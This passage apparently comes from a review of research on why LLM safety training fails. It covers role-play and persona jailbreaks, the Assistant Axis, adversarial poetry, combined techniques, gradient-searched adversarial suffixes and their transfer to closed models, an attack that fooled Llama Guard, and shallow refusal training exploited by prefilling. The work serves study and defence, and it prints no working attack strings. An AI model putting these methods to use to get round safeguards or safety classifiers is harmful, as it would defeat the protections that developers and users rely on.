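The researchers argued that competing objectives come from what the training optimises, regardless of the model's size. For example, OpenAI penalised InstructGPT for departing from its earlier behaviour, and also rewarded some versions for predicting ordinary text. Such training pulls a model back towards plausible continuations even while the developer is teaching it to refuse. The researchers suggested that a full solution might require putting human values into pretraining.

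"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) argued for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64 will not notice a harmful request or answer written in it, and human reviewers have the same difficulty with text they can't decipher. Attackers can also use models to help disguise requests, as the researchers did when they had GPT-4 pick out the suspicious words to hide.

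The experiment included no filters, so it didn't test parity. The argument also has a gap, because a weak filter could block whatever it can't read. That would stop the Base64 attack, but it would also block programmers who paste in encoded data for good reasons. A developer willing to refuse more harmless requests can therefore rely on less parity.

### Was the chatbot playing a different character?

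People who used DAN tended to describe it as a personality they had let out. Some writers took this idea seriously and explained jailbreaks in terms of characters.

The best-known version is *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which Cleo Nardo posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. Nardo claimed that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to get the model to show the exact opposite. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games.

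Nardo gave three reasons. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite then only requires reversing the traits. And stories that introduce a hero usually introduce a matching villain. Nardo argued that once a developer specifies a polite assistant, a model trained on such text can easily produce the matching villain, and that DAN was ChatGPT's.

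The post also claimed that the bad character would eventually take over any long conversation. A polite answer could come from a polite character or from a rebel pretending to be polite, but a single rude answer rules out the polite character. By this argument, the model can switch from good to bad but not back.

Commenters found a mistake in this argument. Suppose a good character always answers politely, a bad one does so half the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each polite answer doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so after ten the odds are 1,024 to 1. At the start, the chance that a rude answer will ever appear is only 50%, because half the time the character is good.

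Others replied that a model can consider only a limited amount of text. If it considers only the last ten answers, the probability of the bad character never falls below 1 in 1,025, so it will turn up in a long enough conversation. Nardo conceded that the original maths was probably wrong and that the switch was not inevitable. Another commenter asked how reinforcement learning could strengthen a hidden bad character that never appeared in training, since training can only reward behaviour that occurs. A later reply on the same forum, *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023), doubted that the effect would hold for simple traits already common in the training data.

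The post's evidence was thin. It consisted mostly of reported conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, other people's findings about reinforcement learning, and one jailbreak that Nardo had written the day before.

In May 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds) gave a more cautious account, comparing a chatbot to an improvising performer who settles on a part as the scene goes on. The developer's instructions introduce a helpful assistant, but the user's messages also become part of the script and can gradually override that introduction. On this view, a jailbroken chatbot has switched to another of the many characters that its training text allows it to imitate, and there is no true self underneath for it to reveal. The paper offers a way of thinking about chatbots and reports no experiments.

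### Measuring characters inside a model

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested the idea of characters directly in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and averaged them for each character.

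The characters differed mainly along one direction, which was very similar in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at one end, near the models' ordinary assistant behaviour, while ghosts, bards and tricksters were towards the other end. The researchers subtracted the characters' average activations from the ordinary assistant's average activations and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

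The researchers then tried 1,100 jailbreaks that asked the models to take on a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Between 65.3% and 88.5% succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the same questions directly. Pushing a model's activations towards the assistant end while it was answering greatly reduced the harmful answers. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless reply.

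A gentler method, activation capping, corrects the model only when it has moved too far from the assistant. If h stands for the activations at one layer of the network, v for the Assistant Axis and τ for a chosen threshold, the correction is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie in the assistant's direction. With a threshold of 5, for example, a model at 6 is left alone, while a model at 3 gets a push of 2. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, this removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

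This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's position on the axis and its behaviour changed too. However, they chose their settings partly by how well those settings worked on these jailbreaks, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones. At least 40% of the harmful answers also remained, which suggests the change of character is a large part of why such jailbreaks work, but probably not all of it.

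The models also drifted from the assistant character without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional troubles or asked about the model's own nature. The further a model had moved after one message, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in the next (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The type of character mattered too, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two characters were about equally far from the assistant.

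Other researchers have isolated single traits in a similar way. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, they describe a trait in ordinary language, then compare average activations in two contrasting groups of answers. The difference between the averages, called a persona vector, can be used to monitor or suppress the trait.

Experiments now provide good support for the general claim that the assistant is one character among many and that role-play prompts move a model away from it. Lu and colleagues describe the assistant as only loosely tethered. Nardo's more dramatic claims have much less support. The characters at the far end of the axis include bards and ghosts, which are not malicious opposites of the assistant. A model's position also depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position, which is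 hard to reconcile with the idea that a bad character persists once it appears. Nobody in this debate measured whether training for a trait makes its opposite easier to produce.

The character explanation also doesn't cover many jailbreaks. A request in Base64 involves no character, and Claude v1.3 answered such requests while refusing nearly all role-play. For DAN and similar prompts, the two explanations fit together quite well, since staying in character is one of the goals that can compete with refusing.

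### Poems and other disguises

If refusal training covers only familiar kinds of request, rewriting a request in an unusual style should still get past it in much newer models. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with verse on 25 models from nine companies, giving each model every prompt once, with no follow-up.

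The researchers first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction. The models complied with 62% of them on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with all 20, GPT-5 with two, and GPT-5 nano with none.

The larger experiment is more informative because it compares each poem with the plain version of the same request. A language model turned 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse. The verse versions raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%, with very large differences between models.

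| Model | Plain request | Same request in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The DeepSeek and Google results are about what mismatched generalization predicts. The last four rows show that the weakness is not universal, despite the paper's title. Verse made little difference to OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models in this experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with poems than without. The team used the companies' default settings, so the results can't show whether these models resisted because of their training or some additional safeguard.

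Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often refused more, and suggested that these models might not understand what a poem was asking for. That would match the pattern seen with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. Success rates on the converted poems rose with size across the three GPT-5 models, from 1.5% to 3.7% to 6.1%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with more poems than the larger Opus 4.1, and Google's three Gemini models were almost equally vulnerable.

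The study also doesn't show which features of a poem make it work. It could be the metaphors, rhythm, unusual vocabulary or storytelling, but the team didn't separate their effects. Bisconti later told The New York Times that poetry was just one of many styles that would work. The article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, reports that poetry tricked 31 AI systems, but that number seems to come from the same group's next study.

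In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in five literary and scholarly styles, none of them poetry. They tested 31 models, including several released that year. The models complied with 3.8% of the plain requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones, with rates ranging from 37% to 65% depending on the style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, complying with 9%, while GPT-5.4 complied with 30% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 81%.

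The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, though it is large enough that some measurement error would not matter much. Three language models judged the answers and were told to call an answer unsafe when in doubt, and a rambling interpretation of an obscure text leaves more room for doubt than a plain refusal. Besides changing the style, the rewritten requests asked the model to carry out a demanding analysis whose result would contain the harmful information. Completing a task competes with refusing, so the study exploits both of the weaknesses that *Jailbroken* described, as Galisai and colleagues say.

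### Combining methods

Wei's team found that combinations of simple methods worked best, and suggested that they might also be the hardest to defend against because so many are possible. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) reported a similar result for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety before answering, which no chatbot did in early 2023. The success rate was 14.3% for one technique alone and 71.4% for three together.

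The percentages are less precise than they sound because they count categories of harm, one in seven and five in seven. The test used 70 requests, ten per category, but the rates don't show how many of those succeeded. Two of the three techniques together worked as well as all three.

Shida and colleagues think that the combined tasks leave the model too little capacity to apply its rules, but they didn't measure anything inside the model that would confirm this. Their simpler explanation, that training had covered the techniques one at a time but not together, agrees with the earlier results on GPT-4 and Claude, although their own evidence comes from only one small model.

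Much stronger models do better but still fail. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) tested three models with an automated attacker that used four families of jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it was. All three tested models resisted most attacks, but Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 confirmed harmful answers, Fable 5 gave 620, and the newer Fable 5.1 gave 1,282. Most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies, but the totals differed mainly because some models resisted persuasion better than others.

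## What did automatically generated suffixes add, and why did they transfer between models?

People devised the jailbreaks of early 2023 by hand, inventing a character, a poem or an encoding and trying it out. Researchers who attacked image classifiers, programs that label pictures, had automated this kind of work about ten years earlier. They computed small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, that made the classifier mislabel it. By mid-2023 several teams had tried to do the same to chatbots, mostly without success.

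In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, published in June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues examined whether chatbots could withstand this kind of attack or whether the search methods were too weak to find the inputs that would break them. They ran two existing methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot, trying only to make it produce a few toxic words. The better method succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with 84% on GPT-2, an older model with no refusal training.

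The team then tested the search methods on cases where a working input was known to exist. They built these cases by trying huge numbers of inputs on GPT-2 until they found some that made it produce a very unlikely word. The better method found a working input in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because it misses most of the inputs known to exist, its failure to break a chatbot can't show that the chatbot is robust.

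Carlini and colleagues found it much easier to attack models through images than through text. By altering the images given to four open systems that accept both, they got toxic output every time. They conjectured that a better search over text would work on text-only chatbots too.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that reliably produces adversarial suffixes, strings that make a model likely to comply when a user adds them to a harmful request.

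### How a computer can search for a jailbreak

An automated search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model would begin its answer by agreeing to the request, since a model that begins that way usually goes on to answer (the next section explains why). They wrote the objective as a loss, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log P(affirmative opening | request + suffix)

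An opening with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1.

The opening is several tokens long, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If it has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, the opening has a probability of about 0.001. Raising each token's probability to 0.98 raises the opening's probability to about 0.9.

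Wei and colleagues had also used affirmative openings, but they told the model to start with one, and a developer can train a model to ignore such an instruction. The search doesn't need an explicit instruction because it keeps whatever tokens lower the loss, whether or not they mean anything to a person. Most of the resulting suffixes look like gibberish, although a few contain fragments that resemble an instruction to agree.

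Targeting an affirmative opening also makes it possible to find one suffix for many requests, because nearly any request can have such an opening, whereas a complete harmful answer fits only one. The team added up the losses for 25 requests, and in some experiments for several models, and searched for a single suffix that lowered the total.

Searching over text is hard because there are so many possible strings and no small steps between them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 strings of ten tokens. An attacker who works with images can use the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, to adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that helps the attack. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between two of them.

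Gradients still help because a language model first converts every token into numbers. The gradient for those numbers gives a rough estimate of which replacement tokens would lower the loss. The estimate is unreliable because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. The search therefore uses gradients only to pick promising candidates, then runs the model on them to see which ones lower the loss.

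The method mostly used existing techniques. In a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the co-author Zico Kolter (2023) called it "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradients. Earlier researchers had often let the numbers representing tokens change freely and then looked for tokens that matched the result, but usually none did.

### Results on the models under attack

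The team tried the method on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built one suffix for each model using 25 harmful requests, then tested each suffix on 100 new ones. The suffix for Vicuna succeeded on 98% of the new requests and the suffix for Llama 2 on 84%. AutoPrompt, the best earlier method they tested, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2.

In a harder test, the attacker had to make the model output an exact harmful sentence. The new method succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

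Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, so these rates, like those of the earlier studies, don't show whether the answers were correct.

### Results on other companies' models

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. Meta had published the parameters of Llama 2, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept theirs private, so nobody outside those companies could run the search on ChatGPT, Bard or Claude.

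The researchers hadn't planned to attack closed models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team was discussing its results on Meta's chatbot when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked.

The researchers built two suffixes against two sizes of Vicuna, and a third against Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They then measured how well the suffixes transferred to other models, using 388 harmful requests.

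| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% | 1.3% |
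| At least one of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

The last row represents an attacker who tries each suffix in turn. PaLM 2's figures are somewhat inflated compared with the others. Its answers varied, so the team generated eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. They had set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give the most predictable answer each time.

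Joining the suffixes made the attack much more effective on GPT-3.5 but less effective on GPT-4, which often failed to process the long string correctly and returned a request for clarification.

When a suffix failed, rewording the request by hand often succeeded. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each request that GPT-3.5 had still refused, and got nearly all of them to work.

The suffixes did less well against GPT-4 than the role-play prompt AIM and the largest combination of simple methods had done in Wei's tests. This comparison is rough because the studies used different requests and judges. The suffixes' main advantage was that a computer could generate them.

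### Why the headline figures differ

Most of the other success rates reported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same paper. Its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models together, while its results overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The detailed results in the table above give 86.6% and 46.9%. SC Media's *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models* used the 84% figure, which makes GPT-4 look much more vulnerable than it was in the detailed results. Schneier's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) included the second pair.

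Zou and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Different parts of the text may use figures from different runs. The detailed results are the best to use because they show which suffixes produced each rate.

The choice of setting matters more than any of these inconsistencies. The success rate on GPT-3.5 rises from 34% to 87% when the attacker tries four suffixes instead of one. The results also give a figure of 88% twice, once for getting Vicuna to produce exact sentences and once for Llama 2 on the 25 requests used to build the suffix, and neither is a success rate on new requests.

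### How widely suffixes transfer

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested 13 open models and found that a suffix built on one model usually didn't work on others. Many readers had taken the word "universal" in the earlier paper's title to mean that such a suffix would work on most other models.

Researchers rebuilt three suffixes for each of the original combinations of source models, using the original method, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. The suffixes transferred to some extent to the open models MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. For Llama-2-7B-Chat and two other models whose developers had used RLHF or a related method, the average increase was zero.

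Building suffixes directly on such models didn't help much either. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes built for that model raised the rate by an average of only four percentage points. Suffixes built for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the original results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Part of the difference comes from stricter testing. They used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original ones contained the word "bomb", and had a separate model judge the answers rather than checking for typical refusal phrases, as earlier work had. They also averaged over three suffixes, while the original study reported the better of two in one row and the combined success of four in another.

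Averages are the right measure of whether the method works reliably, but an attacker needs only one good suffix. If one search in 20 produces a suffix that transfers, and the searches are independent, 50 searches have a 92% chance of producing at least one. The attacker would still have to try the suffixes on the target, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Meade and colleagues say that this method doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to the more robust models, but that such suffixes may exist.

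They also suggest that training explains the differences. The models that resisted best had learned from preferences between answers, while vulnerable ones such as Vicuna had only imitated examples of good answers, including refusals. Imitation seems to teach a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests without making it hard to attack. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

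### Why they transfer at all

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained their model on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and researchers who attack image classifiers have long known that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitation.

The results fit this explanation less well than they seem to. A single suffix built only on Vicuna had almost the same success rate on GPT-3.5 (34.3%), GPT-4 (34.5%) and PaLM 2 (31.7%), although the team allowed eight attempts per request on PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 stood out only when the attack included Guanaco or combined several suffixes. The explanation does fit the results for Claude, on which the Vicuna suffixes almost never worked.

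Kolter said in his talk that nobody knew why the attacks transferred. He thought the connection between Vicuna and ChatGPT might contribute, but that it couldn't explain why the attacks also worked on other companies' models. His best guess was that the models had all learned from similar text on the internet. Training data contains patterns that mean nothing to people but help a model predict, and two models that learn the same patterns might react to the same meaningless string. Outsiders can't check this explanation for closed models.

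Researchers have since studied transfer in open models, whose internal representations they can examine. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 models from three families using 10,329 jailbreak prompts of many kinds. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checked which prompts each model represented as close to one another. If two models grouped the prompts in much the same way, a jailbreak that was strong on one was likely to work on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

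They then tested distillation directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, using three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose in every pair, for example from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator, including suffixes built for it, also became more likely to work on the original. This is good evidence that Vicuna's training could have helped the attack on ChatGPT, even if most of the answers Vicuna learned from were harmless.

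Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely the failure of refusal training to generalise. Their experiment doesn't really separate these two explanations, because if two models represent requests in similar ways, refusal training will probably leave similar gaps in both.

Models were much easier to attack through images than through text, but two studies in 2024 found that images that jailbreak one open model generally fail on others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* by distinguishing attacks on the input from attacks on a model's internal numbers. If two networks always give the same output for the same input but compute it differently, any change to the input must affect both outputs in the same way, but a change to the internal numbers that works on one network may not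 work on the other.

They worked out how much would carry over if the second network's internal numbers were a random rotation of the first's. For a network that represents its input with H numbers, the effect on the second network averages about

√(2 / (πH))

of the effect on the first, and it is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt. With 4,096 numbers, that is a little over 1%. In the systems they studied, a separate component turns pictures into internal numbers for the language model, so they argue that an attack through a picture behaves like an attack on the internal numbers, while a suffix is ordinary input.

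Their experiments agreed with this. Jailbreaks built directly from internal numbers worked on the targeted language model but almost never on others. Text suffixes built on two image-reading models had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on the other 14, depending on the model. Transfer tended to be stronger between systems built on the same language model. However, the mathematics assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input, so it explains why text attacks *can* transfer, but not why models from different companies respond alike to a string that neither has seen in training.

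A fourth group looked at what the successful suffixes do inside a model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, built 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They used the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. If v is that direction, a the activations for a request alone, and a′ the activations when the suffix follows it, then

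push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing.

In all four models, suffixes with a stronger push were more likely to work on requests they hadn't been built for. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less. To test whether the push caused the success, the team changed the search on Llama 3.2 so that it also favoured a strong push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, which supports a causal role, though the suffixes still rarely worked on that model.

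Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which was hard to break, transferred fairly often to the weaker Qwen 2.5, but those built on Qwen rarely worked on Llama. Ball and colleagues found that the push also helped predict success from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama to analyse. Transfer therefore probably depends on at least the strength of the suffix, the robustness of the target, and the similarity of the two models. These experiments used small open models, and nobody has published the same measurements for ChatGPT or Claude.

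### What the companies said

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Cade Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times on 27 July that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard about the methods earlier that week. The researchers published some of their suffixes and withheld others.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust against such attacks. Google's spokesman, Elijah Lawal, said that Bard already had important guardrails like the ones the research proposed and that Google would keep improving them. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was looking for ways to stop these attacks and that "there is more work to be done". TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* quotes him telling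 Wired that Anthropic was experimenting with ways to strengthen the base model's guardrails. None of the three disputed the results or promised a complete fix.

In the Times article, Meta defended publishing its models in general terms, saying it would speed up progress and help people understand the risks. The Center for AI Safety, where two of the paper's authors worked, criticised Meta's open release in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, writing that it had left the company unable to guard against misuse and had given attackers a model to study for weaknesses that other companies' models might share. But the attack on closed models didn't need Meta's latest release, because the suffixes in the transfer tests came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which were already public.

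A company could easily block the published suffixes by looking for those exact strings. The researchers wrote that the examples in the paper would probably stop working. But in his December talk, more than four months later, Kolter demonstrated a suffix live on ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. ChatGPT refused to explain how to hotwire a car, then explained it when he added the suffix. He said that the attack worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to attack.

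### Filters for improbable text

The suffixes have an obvious weakness, which is that they look strange. An altered picture can look identical to the original, but nobody would mistake most of these strings for normal writing. A developer could therefore use a language model to measure how improbable each message is and block the worst ones. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

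where the loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, as in the attack's own objective. To use made-up numbers, if the tokens of an ordinary sentence typically have a probability of 0.05, its perplexity is 20. If the tokens of a garbled string typically have a probability of 0.0002, its perplexity is 5,000.

Meade and colleagues list filtering among the defences that researchers soon proposed. Another defence exploits the suffixes' fragility by randomly changing a few characters of the user's message before the model reads it.

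A perplexity filter can't stop DAN or a harmful request in verse, because both use fairly normal language. It will also block some harmless messages that contain pasted code, tables or badly scanned documents. Loosening the threshold reduces this over-refusal but lets more attacks through. An attacker can also search for text that is both effective and probable. Other automated attacks use a language model to write the jailbreak, which produces readable prose from the start.

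Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about detectors in general, because attackers who targeted the detector and the classifier together had beaten every detector built for images. They noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to have its own filter, which often blocked any answer, and they got past it with some manual preparation earlier in the conversation.

In his talk, Kolter described an attack on Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released in December 2023 to judge whether conversations are safe. His team attacked it the day it was released and found a string that made it label anything before the string as safe, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Kolter acknowledged that Meta hadn't designed Llama Guard to withstand such attacks. The example also doesn't show whether a perplexity filter would have caught the string, because that kind of filter detects strange text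 rather than harmful content.

### Why search changed the argument about patching

Before July 2023, a developer could reasonably hope to keep up with jailbreaks by fixing them one at a time. The supply depended on how many people were willing to write them for fun, and a good one took an hour or a day. Many people then posted theirs on Reddit or Jailbreak Chat, where the developer could find them and add them to the training data.

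A search needs only computing time and an open model. Kolter told Metz that a search could quickly produce any number of new attacks. The later study by Ball and colleagues produced 40,000 suffixes, although many were weak. An attacker can also prepare everything privately, so the closed model's developer sees nothing until someone pastes in a finished suffix. Blocking one suffix doesn't stop new ones, and retraining a model on known suffixes raises the same problem, which a later section discusses.

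The strongest evidence against this came from Claude 2, which complied with only 2.1% of requests even when the attacker could try four suffixes. A list of blocked strings couldn't explain that result, because the suffixes were new. Zou and colleagues warned that the figure might be misleading, because they had no open model that imitated Claude as closely as Vicuna imitated ChatGPT, and because the website's filter might have lowered it. They did test suffixes built on open models trained on Claude's answers. These had the highest average success rate across a group of closed models, but the average doesn't show whether they worked better on Claude.

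Kolter thought Anthropic had found something that helped, and said in December that it had since made Claude 1 much more robust too. His team could still break it with a little manual work. He took this as a sign that his team's automated search wasn't good enough yet, because a search should in principle find anything a person can.

The researchers doubted that developers would win, mainly because of the history of image classifiers. After a decade of work, the best defences for image classifiers were slow, made the classifier less accurate on normal pictures, and protected only against a narrowly defined kind of attack, so hardly anyone used them.

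## How deep does refusal training go inside the model?

In December 2022, days after the first ChatGPT jailbreaks, Eliezer Yudkowsky conjectured about why they were so easy. To predict internet text, a network has to learn complicated, general abilities that many of its parts come to share. If a developer later trains it not to use an ability in certain cases, removing the ability would take large changes to the network, while adding an exception would take only small ones. Yudkowsky guessed that training finds the small changes first, so it adds exceptions and leaves the ability intact. A request for a poem about hotwiring a car might then fail to activate the part of the network that holds the exception.

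Another participant in the discussion replied that people who avoid a subject can still think about it, but they notice when they are about to mention it and stop. So it is not a flaw in itself that a model can still reason about subjects it is trained to avoid, and a chatbot that could not reason about poisons would be little use to a pharmacist. But this does not explain why ChatGPT's patches worked so much worse than a person's self-restraint. The participant suspected the reason was simply that developers had far less data for teaching a model what to withhold than for teaching it to write.

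Yudkowsky added that nobody could check his conjecture, because nobody understood the inner workings of neural networks in enough detail. Researchers have since checked parts of it on open models. Refusal training could be "shallow" in at least three measurable ways. Refusal could depend on the first few words of the answer, rely on a small part of the network, or be easy to undo.

### The first few words of the answer

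Open chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 refused requests in very similar words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and to Google's similar-sized Gemma. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Those openings alone can make a model much less likely to give harmful answers. The team tested the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had been pretrained but not trained to refuse. Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole answer itself, and to 2.1% when the team started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining that text which opens with a refusal seldom goes on to give instructions,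 so a developer can make a model look safe by changing little except how its answers begin.

To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chatbot with its base version token by token. They collected a harmful answer to every request, using a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its refusals in an earlier experiment. Then they ran the answers through both models and compared the predictions at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

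D = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the chatbot gives to a possible next token, q is the probability that the base model gives to it, and the sum covers all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ.

An example with invented probabilities shows what a shallow result would look like. Suppose that an answer has only two parts, an opening and the rest. The base model opens by complying 70% of the time, and after such an opening it goes on to give harmful content 95% of the time. Refusal training cuts the 70% to 1% and changes nothing else. The chance of a harmful answer falls from 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, to 0.01 × 0.95, or about 1%. At the opening, the divergence is

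0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.70) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.30) ≈ 1.14

and after a complying opening it is zero. In ordinary testing this model would seem almost perfectly safe. But anyone who can get it past the opening will find it just as willing as the base model, with a 95% chance of harmful content.

The real models showed roughly this pattern. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

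Qi and colleagues then tested the consequence by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting Llama continue. Llama almost never gave a harmful answer when it started from nothing, but it did so 42.1% of the time after five harmful tokens, 51.5% after ten, and 57.0% after 40. Some companies let customers supply the start of a model's answer in a similar way, and Anthropic offered this for Claude as a way to steer the output.

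Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the judge model did not classify the result as harmful in 43% of cases. Some of those answers may have failed for other reasons, but the training probably had at least some effect beyond the opening. The phrase "few tokens deep" in the paper's title fairly describes where most of the change was, but slightly exaggerates how completely it stopped there.

A refusal that depends on a few tokens can also fail by chance. When the team sampled answers repeatedly at different randomness settings, without rewording the requests, Llama gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests.

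### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues attribute refusal training's focus on the opening of a response to the examples that models learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that gives half the instructions for a bomb and then declines. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the chatbot writes. Once the chatbot nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in what to do after one.

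If this is right, supplying the missing examples should help. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time the refusal came after one to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and otherwise it came immediately. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
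|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, requests from the original suffix study | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied randomness, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied randomness, a second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

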